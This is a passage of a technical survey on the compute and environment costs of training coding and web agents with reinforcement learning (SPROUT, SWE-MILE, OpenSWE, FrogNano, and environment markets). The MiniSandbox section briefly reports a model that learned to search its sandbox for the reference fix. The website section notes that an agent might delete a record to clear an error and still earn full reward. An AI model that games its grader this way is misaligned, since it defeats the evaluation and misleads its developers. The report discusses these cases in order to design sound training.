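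The two columns come from different models, so the generation times are only roughly comparable. But the final tests took 34 times as long for a package, and that difference has little to do with the model.

### Groups that teach the model nothing

If every turn carried an independent 1% risk of a fatal mistake, 37% of attempts would succeed at 100 turns, 13% at 200 and 2% at 400. Real agents correct many of their mistakes, so their success rates should fall more slowly.

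Because GRPO learns only from groups of attempts with mixed results, more groups are wasted as the success rate falls. Each group has eight attempts, so dividing eight by the share of useful groups gives the average number of attempts needed per useful group. The table converts that number to H100-hours, using the DeepSWE agent's average of 0.09 H100-hours per attempt.

| Success rate | Useful groups | Attempts per useful group | GPU-hours per useful group | Cost |
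|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | 8.5 | 0.76 | $3.00 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 | 1.3 | $5.00 |
| 5% | 34% | 24 | 2.1 | $8.40 |
| 2% | 15% | 54 | 4.8 | $18.90 |
| 1% | 8% | 104 | 9.3 | $36.50 |

If the success rate falls from 30% to 2%, a useful group therefore costs six times as much, even if the attempts stay the same length. If the attempts also become four times as long, each one costs 6.6 times as much, and the cost of a useful group rises about 40-fold.

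Larger groups let more of the hard tasks contribute to each update, but they don't reduce the number of attempts needed per success. At a success rate of 2%, a team needs 54 attempts per useful group with groups of eight and 67 with groups of 32.

Cui's team discards groups with identical results and draws more tasks until the batch is full. This keeps updates useful but does not recover the GPU time spent on the discarded groups. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains research agents on records of up to 128,000 tokens, with more than 75 tool calls. It reports that early versions of the model make poor use of such long attempts, so its recipe lengthens the attempts gradually.

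### SPROUT: restarting from the middle

An attempt that fails after two hours may have gone wrong only in the last ten minutes. SPROUT saves the state after every turn so that new attempts can start just before the mistake. Each attempt runs in a small virtual machine. SPROUT stores only the disk blocks that changed during the turn, along with the conversation up to that point. The harness doesn't allow background processes, so SPROUT doesn't need to save the machine's memory, but the agent can't do work that depends on a server running between commands.

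During training, the model first makes two attempts at a task from the beginning. If at least one passes, the model picks a point in each attempt, and three new attempts continue from each point without help. If both fail, the model reads the records and the test output, chooses where to restart, and plans a correction. It then writes the next turn from that point as if it had reached the correction without seeing that information. A judge rejects turns that mention hidden tests or other attempts, and the model continues from the accepted turn without further help. This produces eight graded attempts, six of which start partway through the task.

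The team had considered giving the correction as a message from outside, but models tended to recite such messages and quote the names of hidden tests. Removing the message before training would then leave the record full of replies to a message that was no longer there. A correction written as an ordinary turn can stay in the record.

When both original attempts fail, a successful continuation gets an advantage of 1 and a failed one gets 0. The model trains on the entire record of the first successful continuation from each failed attempt, including the part taken from that attempt. If continuations start halfway through on average, a group costs as much as five full attempts instead of eight, a saving of 37.5%.

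SPROUT cut the time per training update by 39.5%, from 3.77 hours with ordinary GRPO to 2.28 hours, or from 30 GPU-hours to 18. These runs trained all of Qwen3.8-27B's parameters on eight B300 GPUs, using 2,115 tasks with unusually long reference fixes. Each update used 256 attempts with records of up to 128,000 tokens. One pass through the tasks would take 66 updates, or about 2,000 GPU-hours with GRPO and 1,200 with SPROUT. At the B200 price, which may be too low for a B300, the pass would cost $15,900 with GRPO and $9,600 with SPROUT.

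| Benchmark | Tasks | Before training | GRPO | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 51 | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| DeepSWE benchmark | 113 | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |

The benchmarks are small. SPROUT's lead over GRPO on SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard is five tasks, and its gain over the untrained model on DeepSWE is four, which could be chance. Ordinary GRPO also made the model worse on two benchmarks. This looks like the unstable training that Arctic-SWE found in public recipes, so a repaired GRPO recipe might have narrowed SPROUT's lead.

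Saved states help little on their own. In a test without training, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 46.0% of the DeepSWE benchmark on its first attempts. Restarting failed attempts without a written correction raised this to only 49.6%. The full method reached 85.8%, though it used more restarts. When the model was told only that an attempt had failed, and not which tests failed or why, it solved 53.1%. An outside group therefore needs graders that explain failures as well as software that saves states.

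### SWE-MILE: a reward for each step

SWE-MILE leaves attempts at full length and tries to extract more information from them. Each attempt gets a second sandbox, called the shadow. Whenever the model changes the code, the shadow repeats the change and runs the tests while the model carries on working. The training software combines the results into a progress score:

Φ = 0.05 × N + 0.2 × V

V = f − 0.1 × [b > 0] − 0.5 × b

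N measures the model's progress in finding and reading the files that the reference fix touches. A file counts as 0.2 once its path appears in search results and as 1 once the model has seen its contents. The variable f is the share of failing tests that now pass, and b is the share of working tests that the model has broken. The term in brackets is 1 if the model has broken any tests and 0 otherwise.

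The reward for a step is the change in Φ. Suppose an issue involves two files and four failing tests, while 200 other tests pass. Reading one of the files earns 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. An edit that fixes three tests but breaks one of the 200 earns 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.1 − 0.0025) = 0.13. Earlier steps also receive part of this reward, and the amount shrinks by 10% with each step back.

The software then adds the step rewards to the usual advantage for the final result. If two of 16 attempts pass, every step of a failed attempt starts with an advantage of −2/15 = −0.13. The edit that fixed three tests ends up at about zero, while useless steps stay at −0.13.

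The agent gets no reward for rereading a file, and it loses as much reward for breaking working code as it gains for repairing it later. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that rewards based on changes in a score of this kind can leave the best course of action unchanged. SWE-MILE's extra credit for earlier steps does not follow that form exactly, so the result is only partly reassuring.

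Cui and colleagues, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tencent, trained Qwen3.5-9B to fix issues and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to write packages, with 16 attempts per task. They used 64 GPUs, which would cost about $6,000 a day if they were H100s. Doc2Repo and NL2Repo-Bench measure how well a model writes packages.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | SWE-MILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 53.6% | 58.2% | 63.8% |
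| SWE-bench Pro | 30.8% | 33.9% | 39.3% |
| Doc2Repo | 48.4 | 51.3 | 54.7 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 25.7 | 28.0 | 33.1 |

The best rival method, which has a second model judge the attempts, scored 60.5% on SWE-bench Verified. Removing the test-based part of the step reward lowered SWE-MILE's score to 60.7%, and removing the file-based part lowered it to 62.0%. The team reports each method's best checkpoint, so all these scores are somewhat inflated.

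SWE-MILE also kept attempts short. On SWE-bench Verified, GRPO lengthened the average attempt from 80 turns to 114, while the SWE-MILE model averaged 82. Because the amount of text processed grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, the GRPO model would process nearly twice as much text per attempt as the SWE-MILE model.

The shadow tests take little time on short tasks. An issue-repair attempt needed about four tests of seven seconds each, which delayed the attempt by only two seconds. A package attempt needed about 27 tests of more than five minutes each, or 2.3 hours of testing for half an hour of work by the model. Cui's team ran these tests on processors that would otherwise have sat idle beside the GPUs. A group renting sandboxes at 20 cents an hour would pay about 46 cents per package attempt.

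### Whether intermediate rewards are needed

In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a reward for the final result can be enough. They trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated everyday apps by writing Python, and rewarded an attempt only if it passed every test. Under the turn and token limits used in training, the model's score rose from 22.8% to 79.5%. The team plans to publish the code under Alibaba's name, so they may not strictly be an outside group, although they started from released weights.

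During training, the model tried each of 90 tasks 32 times per update, for 259,200 attempts over 90 updates. A small penalty kept it close to the starting model, and each update used a new batch of attempts. The run took about 2,690 GPU-hours, or $10,500 at the H100 price. Giving partial credit for the share of tests passed lowered the final score by 1.8 points, while cutting the attempts per task from 32 to eight in each update lowered it by 16.4. However, the eight-attempt run also made only a quarter as many attempts in total, and Pu's team calls a comparison with equal computing the most important missing check.

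Part of the success came from repairing the environment. Earlier runs stalled near 47% because the team hadn't noticed sandbox faults, and similar recipes reached 73 to 74% after the team stabilized the servers. That gain is larger than the effect of any training setting the team tested.

The results of Pu and Cui conflict less than they seem to. Pu's team tested partial credit at the end of an attempt but did not test rewards for individual steps. Cui's own GRPO run, which used final results, also improved the model, though by less. Arctic-SWE trained the same Qwen3.5-9B without step rewards and reached 65.7% on SWE-bench Verified, slightly above SWE-MILE. The two teams used different tasks and harnesses, but step rewards are evidently not necessary to reach that level.

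The settings also differ in how much compute each attempt takes. An AppWorld attempt took 37 GPU-seconds, so 32 of them took about 20 GPU-minutes. A full attempt in SPROUT's GRPO run took seven GPU-minutes, so 32 would take nearly four GPU-hours. Running more attempts works while each one takes little compute and a few of them succeed. At a success rate of one in a thousand, it becomes impractical, and intermediate rewards or restarts help more. Pu and colleagues limit their claim to tasks that take tens of turns and that a program can check.

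### When each step trains a model

In machine-learning engineering, the agent writes a program to train a model, checks the model's score, and tries again. Running the program is the slow step. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that running the agent's code took 196 seconds on average for tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from Kaggle competitions, mainly because the datasets were large, averaging about four million samples.

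Zhou's team at Meta therefore used language models to create small substitutes for 60 of these tasks. One model extracts a task's structure and applies it to a new subject, and another writes a program that generates the data according to a hidden rule. For example, a competition to identify animals in photographs became a task of classifying road damage in 147 blurred synthetic images. The pipeline also runs several simple solutions to set thresholds for bronze, silver and gold medals. It discarded about a quarter of its 1,200 initial tasks and supplied 848 for training, most with 120 to 150 samples.

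Average running time for the code fell from 196 seconds on the original tasks to 14 on the substitutes. The training run had 100 updates, each with 16 tasks and four attempts per task, for a total of 6,400 attempts. If each attempt used all 20 permitted turns and occupied one H200 while its code ran, execution would take about 7,000 GPU-hours on the original tasks and 500 on the substitutes. The substitutes would therefore save almost $30,000.

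The benefit to the trained models is harder to judge because the test set has only 22 competitions. After training, Qwen3-30B-A3B won medals in six competitions, up from three, and the 8-billion-parameter model won medals in five, also up from three. With a different harness, AIDE, the larger model won three medals both before and after training. Tiny datasets also give an agent little practice in managing long training jobs.

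These models earned partial rewards for a valid submission and for each medal threshold they reached. When Zhou's team rewarded only correct formatting and gold medals, the 30-billion-parameter model won three medals instead of six. This does not contradict Pu's result, because if each attempt has a 5% chance of gold, only 19% of groups of four would contain both gold and non-gold results.

*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) keeps the slow environment but trains the agent to use time well. The method estimates the agent's average reward per unit of time, then subtracts that rate times each action's duration from the action's reward. A ten-minute action therefore needs a higher reward than a ten-second one to score equally well. With Qwen3.5-4B and a fixed time budget, the method earned 19.2% more reward on MLE-bench than ordinary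 reinforcement learning.

### The longest tasks so far

The longest training attempts in these projects came when SWE-MILE's larger model wrote packages. These attempts could run up to 500 turns and 256,000 tokens, and averaged 112 turns and 29 minutes before the final tests. None of the teams timed people on its training tasks, but a programmer would probably need days to write a package that passes hundreds of tests. Outside groups may therefore already be training on tasks that take people days. However, these tasks come with a complete specification and detailed tests, which most projects of that length lack.

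Agents on MLE-bench often have 24 hours per task, still far more than the half hour of execution that Zhou's training allowed (20 turns of at most 90 seconds each). If every attempt took a day, 100 synchronous updates would take over three months, however many GPUs the team rented. Asynchronous training could overlap the attempts, but many would then come from a model several versions old.

A group may not need to train at full length. Pu's model trained with limits of 50 turns and 32,000 tokens, and doubling them after training raised its score from 54.6% to 66.1% on a harder test set that includes unfamiliar apps. But Zhou's agent improved only up to 30 turns, then got worse as its records overflowed and it began repeating itself.

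Beyond that point, the harness has to summarise old text or divide the work among sub-agents, so one attempt produces many separate records. *QwenGyre* (2026), a training framework for such agents, keeps only a limited number of records per attempt, because training on all of them may be inefficient. Training for longer tasks also seems to require a wider variety of training tasks. *Marathoner* (2026) reports that its agent kept improving on long software tasks as the number of training tasks grew from 1,000 to 8,000, so a group that wants its agent to handle longer tasks may need to find or build thousands more environments.

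## OpenSWE: 1.47 million dollars for 45,000 coding environments

Most of the coding runs described so far used existing environments. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of building a large collection from scratch. For the OpenSWE project, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partner institutes spent roughly $1.47 million building and filtering 45,320 Python environments from about 12,800 repositories. The team, which is not the one behind AReaL, published the environments and the software that built them.

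### From an old code change to a task

Each environment is made from a GitHub pull request, which is a code change that someone proposed to a project. A useful pull request resolves a described problem, called an issue, and adds tests for it. The builder splits the change into a solution patch, which alters the program, and a test patch, which alters the tests. The text of the issue becomes the agent's instruction, and the agent starts from the repository as it was before the change.

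The hard part is getting the old software to run. A project from 2018 may need an old version of Python, a library release from the same year and a system package missing from its documentation. A person or an agent has to find the right versions, write the installation steps as a Dockerfile (the instructions Docker follows to build a container image), and work out which command runs the tests. The new tests then run twice. They must fail with only the test patch applied and pass once the solution patch is added. If they do, the builder stores the image with the test script and the instruction.

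Few pull requests get that far. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) reports how many were left after each stage of a similar project at Nebius.

| Stage | Pull requests | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| All collected | 29,511,758 | 145,306 |
| Include tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 | 50,797 |
| In repositories worth setting up | 583,809 | 21,692 |
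| Tests fail before the fix and pass after it | 41,349 | 4,006 |
| Issue text is clear enough | 33,049 | 3,701 |
| Same results in three runs | 32,079 | 3,617 |

About one pull request in 920 became a task. The early filters are cheap because they only read records. The expensive stage builds and tests the software, and it eliminated 93% of the remaining candidates.

### How OpenSWE automated the work

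Fu's team started from about 572,000 pull requests. Each came from a Python repository with at least five GitHub stars, had a linked issue, and changed something besides tests. Four agents using DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, then worked on turning each candidate into an environment. The first read the repository's setup instructions and configuration files, and the second wrote the Dockerfile. The third wrote a script to run only the relevant tests, adding new ones where the original tests left a gap. After the two checking runs, the fourth read the logs and sent any error back to the agent that could fix it. It also looked for false successes, such as a script that reported a pass without running any tests.

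In a pilot, many builds failed because downloads timed out, so the team prepared base images for Python 2.7 and 3.5 through 3.14, and copied repositories from a local store instead of fetching them from GitHub. It also kept each image until the Dockerfile changed, which made retries five times as fast when only the test script was wrong.

The work ran on 64 rented machines, each with 32 virtual processors and 128 gigabytes of memory. The machines took jobs from a shared folder, so a crash on one did not stop the others. A cleanup program removed abandoned containers before they filled the disks. The machines finished in about two weeks, and 7.9% of the candidates became environments.

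### What the money paid for

Fu and colleagues base their cost estimate on a ten-day run.

| Item | Total | Per finished environment |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | $865,000 | $19.08 |
| Storage | $13,000 | $0.29 |
| Processors | $7,000 | $0.15 |
| Network | $3,000 | $0.07 |
| Image registry | $3,000 | $0.07 |
| Total | $891,000 | $19.66 |

GPUs account for 97% of the total, presumably because they ran the model behind the agents. Building the images and running the tests took only $7,000 of CPU time. At the H100 price used in earlier sections, the $865,000 spent on GPUs would buy about 221,000 GPU-hours, 24 times as many as DeepSWE's training run used. The main cost of setting up the old software was therefore computing. One month of work from each of the 18 authors, at $200,000 a year, would add $300,000.

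The $19.66 figure includes the cost of failed candidates. Each candidate cost about $1.56, and the team needed nearly 13 for each working environment.

The team spent another $576,000 on finding tasks of suitable difficulty. Some tasks were impossible because the pull request did not solve the issue, while others were trivial because the issue named the file and the text to change. The team had GLM-4.7, a large open-weight model, attempt every task four times. It did the same for 18,800 tasks from SWE-rebench, the Python-only predecessor of SWE-rebench V2. It kept only the successful attempts at tasks that GLM-4.7 had solved once or twice. That left about 13,000 recorded attempts from some 9,000 environments, so the project spent around $160 for each environment that contributed to the training data.

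### What models gained from it

Fu's team fine-tuned two Alibaba base models from 2024, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, on the recorded attempts, without reinforcement learning. For comparison, it also trained them the same way on attempts from SWE-rebench. The models were scored on SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses, with each score averaged over two runs.

| Source of the training attempts | 32B, SWE-agent | 32B, OpenHands | 72B, SWE-agent | 72B, OpenHands |
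|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 50.2% | 51.4% | 63.4% | 62.4% |
| OpenSWE | 62.4% | 59.8% | 66.0% | 65.0% |
| Both | 61.4% | 60.3% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

OpenSWE raised the smaller model's score by 8 to 12 points more than SWE-rebench did. For the larger model, the advantage was only 2.6 points in each harness, which is close to what chance could produce. OpenSWE also has more than twice as many tasks, so its advantage could come from better environments, more of them, or both.

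Fu and colleagues also found that scores kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, and they conclude that more environments would help further. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the training went through the same attempts five times, so more steps did not necessarily mean more environments. Scores also rose on other subjects. The 72B model went from 60.4% to 72.6% on the mathematics problems of MATH-500. However, both models were base models with no training in following instructions, so learning to give an orderly answer could explain part of that gain.

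### Cheaper routes to a task

The Nebius team spent far less per task than OpenSWE. Nebius's agent works out the installation and test commands once per repository, using the latest suitable pull request, and the software reuses them for the repository's other pull requests. The agent therefore ran 21,692 times instead of more than half a million. A run averaged 25 turns and cost about 9 cents at commercial prices for model use, for a total of $1,900. Checking the candidates then took 583,809 Docker builds of 2.7 minutes each, or 26,400 hours of machine time. That comes to $5,300 at the 20 cents an hour used earlier for a small sandbox. Together, the runs and builds cost 22 cents for each of the 32,079 finished tasks, about a ninetieth of OpenSWE's figure. The real cost was higher because this leaves out the repeated test runs and the use of models to judge the issues.

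OpenSWE spent the extra money partly on variety. It covers 3.5 times as many repositories as SWE-rebench V2, with an average of fewer than four tasks from each instead of nine. SWE-rebench V2 reuses one setup for each repository, so a single failure loses all of that repository's tasks, and only about a fifth of the repositories worked. Badertdinov and colleagues tested the setup agent on 103 tasks that already had correct, human-written instructions. It reproduced the reference test results in 27% of single runs, and on 63% of tasks when given ten tries. Ten tries per repository would have cost about $19,000 in model use and could have produced many more tasks. A simpler program, in which the same model followed three fixed steps without exploring, succeeded 12% of the time with one try and only 16% with ten.

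The team also published more than 120,000 cheaper tasks from pull requests that had no linked issue. A model wrote each task's instruction from the pull request's description and the fix. In a sample of 509 such tasks, 23% of the instructions revealed some detail of the implementation, and 2.4% revealed the solution.

*MEnvAgent* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost of the setup itself by reusing finished environments. It looks for one from the same repository, preferably for the same version and otherwise for a slightly newer one, since newer environments usually still support older code. It runs the tests there and, if they fail, adds only the missing commands. The researchers, from the Harbin Institute of Technology and Baidu, tested it on 1,000 pull requests in ten languages. Averaged over two models, it produced a valid environment for 38.4% of them and took 60 minutes per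 attempt. SWE-Factory, the best earlier system that covers all ten languages, succeeded on 29.8% and took 104 minutes. Including failed attempts, each valid environment took MEnvAgent 2.6 hours and SWE-Factory 5.8. At 20 cents an hour, that is 52 cents of sandbox time instead of $1.17, excluding model costs.

Scale-SWE has 100,000 tasks from 5,200 repositories, about 2.2 times as many as OpenSWE. Separate agents set up the environment, write the tests and write the instruction. Fu's team lists only 20,200 of the tasks as public. In the same comparison, Qwen3-30B-A3B rises from 22% to 64% on SWE-bench Verified after training to imitate attempts on Scale-SWE tasks.

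SWE-smith avoids most of the setup work by starting with a repository that already runs and breaking it. It alters, rewrites or reverts code until existing tests fail, and a model then writes an issue describing the fault. The collection has 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories, or about 390 per repository. But artificial faults may teach less than real ones, and DeepSWE's team saw little improvement from SWE-smith.

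### FrogNano: writing tasks during training

All these collections stay the same while the model improves, so more and more of the tasks become too easy. Kim and colleagues instead generated tasks during training for FrogNano, the 4-billion-parameter agent from Microsoft Research. Their system, TaskPilot, takes a working repository from SWE-rebench or Scale-SWE and has a model write a new issue, a reference fix and hidden tests. After the usual two checking runs, the current version of FrogNano attempts the task several times. TaskPilot aims for a success rate of 50%, at which a group of eight attempts almost always includes both successes and failures. It revises or discards tasks that are too easy or too hard.

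Revising the description is sometimes enough to adjust a task's difficulty. In one task, the model must fix a function that finds the narrowest interval containing a given share of a dataset. With the fix and tests unchanged, FrogNano never succeeded when the description left out whether points at the ends of the interval count. It always succeeded when a much shorter description named the function, the failing input and the error message. It succeeded 50% of the time when the description defined the interval exactly but gave no hint about where the bug was.

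Training went through five rounds of 200 updates, each with about 300 new tasks, so the model saw each task around 21 times. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 39.4% before the first round to 49.1%, 53.1%, 56.7%, 59.1% and 61.5% after each successive round. A first attempt at the fifth round brought little improvement, so the team switched to a stronger task-writing model and accepted harder tasks. The new tasks had shorter descriptions and were more varied. Bug fixes made up 85% of the tasks in the first round and 41% in the last. Most of the other tasks involved adding features, restructuring code or making it faster.

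Generated tasks were barely better than real ones at the start. The first 300 generated tasks raised the score to 49.1%, while about 300 real tasks, which the team had also selected for suitable difficulty, raised it to 48.0%. Most of FrogNano's advantage came in later rounds, when the tasks were adjusted as the model improved. Yet Arctic-SWE reached the same level with the same starting model and a fixed set of real tasks, by dropping those the model no longer learned from. Liu and colleagues report that its score stayed between 56.5% and 62.0% from update 220 to update 380, then fell to the mid-to-high 50s by update 500. Keeping the tasks at the right difficulty seems to matter more than whether a model wrote them.

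The cost of the whole FrogNano run can only be estimated. If its 256,000 training attempts took as long as Arctic-SWE's, on the same kind of machine, they used about 1,030 GPU-hours and cost $8,200. Finding tasks of the right difficulty adds to that. If the team tested ten versions for every task it kept, with eight attempts at each, settling on 1,500 tasks would take another 120,000 attempts, or $3,900, plus the charges for the model that wrote the tasks. This would still be far less than the cost of building 1,500 environments by hand, but only because TaskPilot reuses repositories that other groups had already set up to run. Even in the last round, the generated tests covered only 38% of the requirements in the descriptions.

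### Storing and running the containers

Storage grows quickly when every task has its own container image. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares several collections. The table also includes SWE-rebench V2, whose images take up 26.36 tebibytes.

| Collection | Tasks | Storage | Per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,400 | 6 TB | 2.5 GB |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 605 GB | 1.2 GB |
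| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 29 TB | 0.9 GB |
| SWE-smith | 50,000 | 295 GB | 5.9 MB |
| SWE-bench Verified, in MiniSandbox | 500 | 89 GB | 178 MB |
| SWE-smith, in MiniSandbox | 50,000 | 13.5 GB | 0.27 MB |

SWE-smith takes little disk space because hundreds of tasks share an image. SWE-rebench V2 would fill the disks of about five machines like those in DeepSWE's cluster, but a group that trains on 4,000 of its tasks needs only about 3.6 terabytes, which fits on one machine.

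MiniSandbox gives each attempt a private folder instead of a container. It uses two standard Linux features, mount namespaces and `chroot`, to keep programs from seeing files outside that folder. All attempts share a few Python installations, so each environment only needs its own libraries, about 100 megabytes. MiniSandbox stores these libraries compressed and unpacks them when an attempt starts.

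Yuan and colleagues trained three small models on 1,600 SWE-smith tasks, both with and without containers. Both methods worked equally well. For example, a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 5.2% to 8.6% on SWE-bench Verified with containers and from 5.8% to 9.2% without them. Without containers, setting up an environment took 24 seconds instead of 89, and a whole attempt took 273 seconds instead of 367. This saves little money. If each of the run's 100 updates finished 95 seconds sooner, the eight B200s would work about 21 fewer GPU-hours, worth $170. The greater benefit is for groups that have no separate container server, or no permission to run containers on a shared university cluster.

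With 256 environments on one machine, the method overloaded the disk and processors as it unpacked files, and an attempt took 551 seconds, compared with 431 with containers. Using two machines solved this and cut the time to 259 seconds. The method also provides weaker isolation than containers, and Yuan's team advises against running untrusted code in it. That matters in reinforcement learning, since the Arctic-SWE team's 9-billion-parameter model learned to search for a reference fix that was accessible from its sandbox. Many projects also don't work with the simple setup, so Yuan's team kept only the roughly 20,000 SWE-smith tasks that worked with the default installation commands.

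### Who pays after publication

Whoever builds a public collection of tasks pays for it, and any number of groups can then use it. R2E-Gym supplied the tasks for DeepSWE, for Cao's cheaper run and for Arctic-SWE. FrogNano's team wrote its tasks on top of SWE-rebench and Scale-SWE. None of these later groups had to repeat the work of getting the underlying software to run. If ten groups train on OpenSWE, its cost comes to $147,000 per group, but they pay almost none of it. Nebius also has a commercial reason to keep publishing, since groups that train on its tasks need GPUs. A limit on how frontier developers train would not make any of these collections unavailable.

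A group training a different model can't rely on OpenSWE's difficulty filter, because the right difficulty depends on the model. The filter picked tasks that GLM-4.7 solved about a third of the time, and a much smaller model would fail many of them every time. Testing its own model eight times on each of the 45,320 tasks would cost the group about $11,700 at Arctic-SWE's 3 cents per attempt, or $128,000 at DeepSWE's 35 cents. It can avoid most of that cost by testing a sample, or by dropping useless tasks during training as Arctic-SWE did. Either way, it pays much less than the $200 to $2,000 per task that commercial suppliers charge.

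### What the public collections lack

OpenSWE, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith are Python collections. SWE-rebench V2 covers 20 languages, with Python making up 22% of its tasks and Go 21%. Badertdinov and colleagues did not train a model on it, but they tested seven models on 300 of its tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, solving 25% on a single attempt, with 36% in Python and 15% in Go. Some of the failures were due to faulty tasks. In a separate sample of 60 tasks, five models given three tries solved 26 to 34% of the tasks that an automatic check had marked as clean, and 4 to 8% of those it had flagged. The collection includes these labels, so a group can drop flagged tasks before paying for attempts at them.

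Environments also break over time. A stored image keeps the software as it was, but the tests may depend on a website that has since changed. If someone deletes the image, it may be impossible to rebuild once old packages disappear. Roughly a year after SWE-rebench came out, Fu's team ran its 21,300 tasks on the team's own machines, and the reference fix no longer worked in about 2,500 of them, or 12%.

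Each environment has to fit in one container, which rules out systems that need several servers, a separate database or a message queue. Most tasks also involve only small changes. The median task in SWE-rebench V2 alters 34 lines in three files, and 90% of tasks alter no more than 181 lines. These collections therefore offer little practice at the package-length work that SWE-MILE trained on.

Finally, the tasks get easier as starting models improve. When Arctic-SWE began training Qwen3.5-4B on R2E-Gym, all of the model's attempts at a task already got the same result in about half of the groups. Developers of newer models may also have trained on the same repositories, including the fixes that the tasks ask for, since these have been public on GitHub for years. A team that starts from a strong model in 2026 may find tens of thousands of free tasks but be able to learn from only a fraction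 of them.

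## Websites and business software: market prices and open substitutes

Coding tasks are cheap to build partly because the program, its tests and the human-written fix are already public on GitHub. Website owners publish none of this. Their server code and customer database are private, so outsiders see only the pages that reach the browser. An outside group that wants to train an agent to file expense reports or update customer records therefore has to use the live site, buy a copy, or build one.

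### Why live sites are hard to train on

GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, so each attempt should start from the same state. A live site keeps changing while the attempts run. If a shop sells its last blue kettle after three of eight attempts, the remaining five fail whatever the model does. The agent's own actions also have lasting effects. A model learning to reserve restaurant tables could make hundreds of real reservations in a single training update, and the training team cannot reset the restaurant's database.

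Many sites also block automated visitors. For this reason, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, dropped 80 of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses live websites. Barber and Denain note that Amazon blocks most AI agents and has sued the search company Perplexity over its shopping tool. *MintAct* (2026), which describes an agent for web and other digital environments, lists slow networks, bot detection and poor reproducibility as the main problems with reinforcement learning on the live web.

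A copy avoids these problems, but somebody has to fill it with believable data, create user accounts with the right permissions, and provide a grader and a way to reset everything between attempts. If the task is to file an $84 taxi fare as a travel expense, the grader has to read the database afterwards and check that exactly one new report exists, with the right amount, category and employee. It can't look for one particular sequence of clicks, because several routes lead to the form. It should also check that the agent left every other record alone. Otherwise, an agent that deletes an old report to clear an error message would still earn the full reward.

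One copy can support many tasks, which offsets some of this work. Barber and Denain report that a copy of a program such as Excel might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment usually supports just one.

### What developers pay

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counts more than 35 companies that sell training environments. Some hire overseas developers to imitate the pages of services such as DoorDash and Uber Eats, and OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies to develop ChatGPT Agent. Older data suppliers such as Mercor, Surge and Turing sell environments too. Most of the prices in the table come from Barber and Denain's interviews in early 2026.

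| What the buyer gets | Price | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Several interviewees |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the non-exclusive price | Two founders of environment companies |
| A whole contract | $300,000 to $500,000, or over $1 million a quarter | A researcher and a founder |

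An outside group that bought ten ordinary website copies and 50 tasks for each would pay $200,000 for the sites and between $100,000 and $1 million for the tasks, compared with DeepSWE's GPU bill of $36,100. The group would have little reason to pay for exclusivity, which is worth most to a developer that wants to stay ahead of its rivals. But it would be a small customer in a market where a single contract is often larger than the group's entire budget.

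Barber and Denain's interviewees considered quality control the main limit on supply. One founder said experts are fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work is hard. A researcher said suppliers have to make sure contractors aren't leaving the work to a language model. Another complained that many website copies are too buggy to train on because a model wrote them with little supervision. Interviewees thought that knowledge of the subject and long experience with the best current models matter more for writing good tasks than skill in machine learning.

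Investors were still funding the market later in the year. Dina (2026) reports in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that the company's backers in July included people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

### Whether environments are the bottleneck

The estimate of $2,400 in computing per task, quoted earlier, comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. The three work at Mechanize, which sells environments. In August 2025 they saw attempts of about 100,000 tokens on the hardest tasks and expected 500,000 within a year. They priced the tokens at $15 per million, which is what xAI charged for text from its Grok 4 model, because a developer could sell the same computing to customers at that rate. With 64 attempts per task, one training run then spends

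64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

on each task, and a developer that uses the task in five runs spends $2,400. Erdil and colleagues conclude that developers should pay thousands of dollars for a good task, since a bad one wastes computing worth as much. The result depends heavily on the projected length. With attempts of 100,000 tokens, the same formula gives $480 for all five runs.

Even so, developers spend far more on computing than on environments. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. The comparison is rough because the companies differ in size.

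Developers may spend less on environments than on computing because they can't find enough good environments, so the gap in spending doesn't refute the claim that environments are the bottleneck. A developer with enough money can order more computing, but a supplier that doubles its output of tasks has to find and supervise twice as many people, and quality may fall.

Mechanize's argument leads to nearly the opposite conclusion for an outside group, which has less computing to waste and so less reason to buy expensive tasks. In a web-training run described below, each attempt at a task by an 8-billion-parameter model costs about 12 cents in GPU time. Even if the model attempts every task five times, a $200 task costs over 300 times as much as the computing spent on it. With that budget, a group gets more from thousands of cheap tasks, even if some are faulty.

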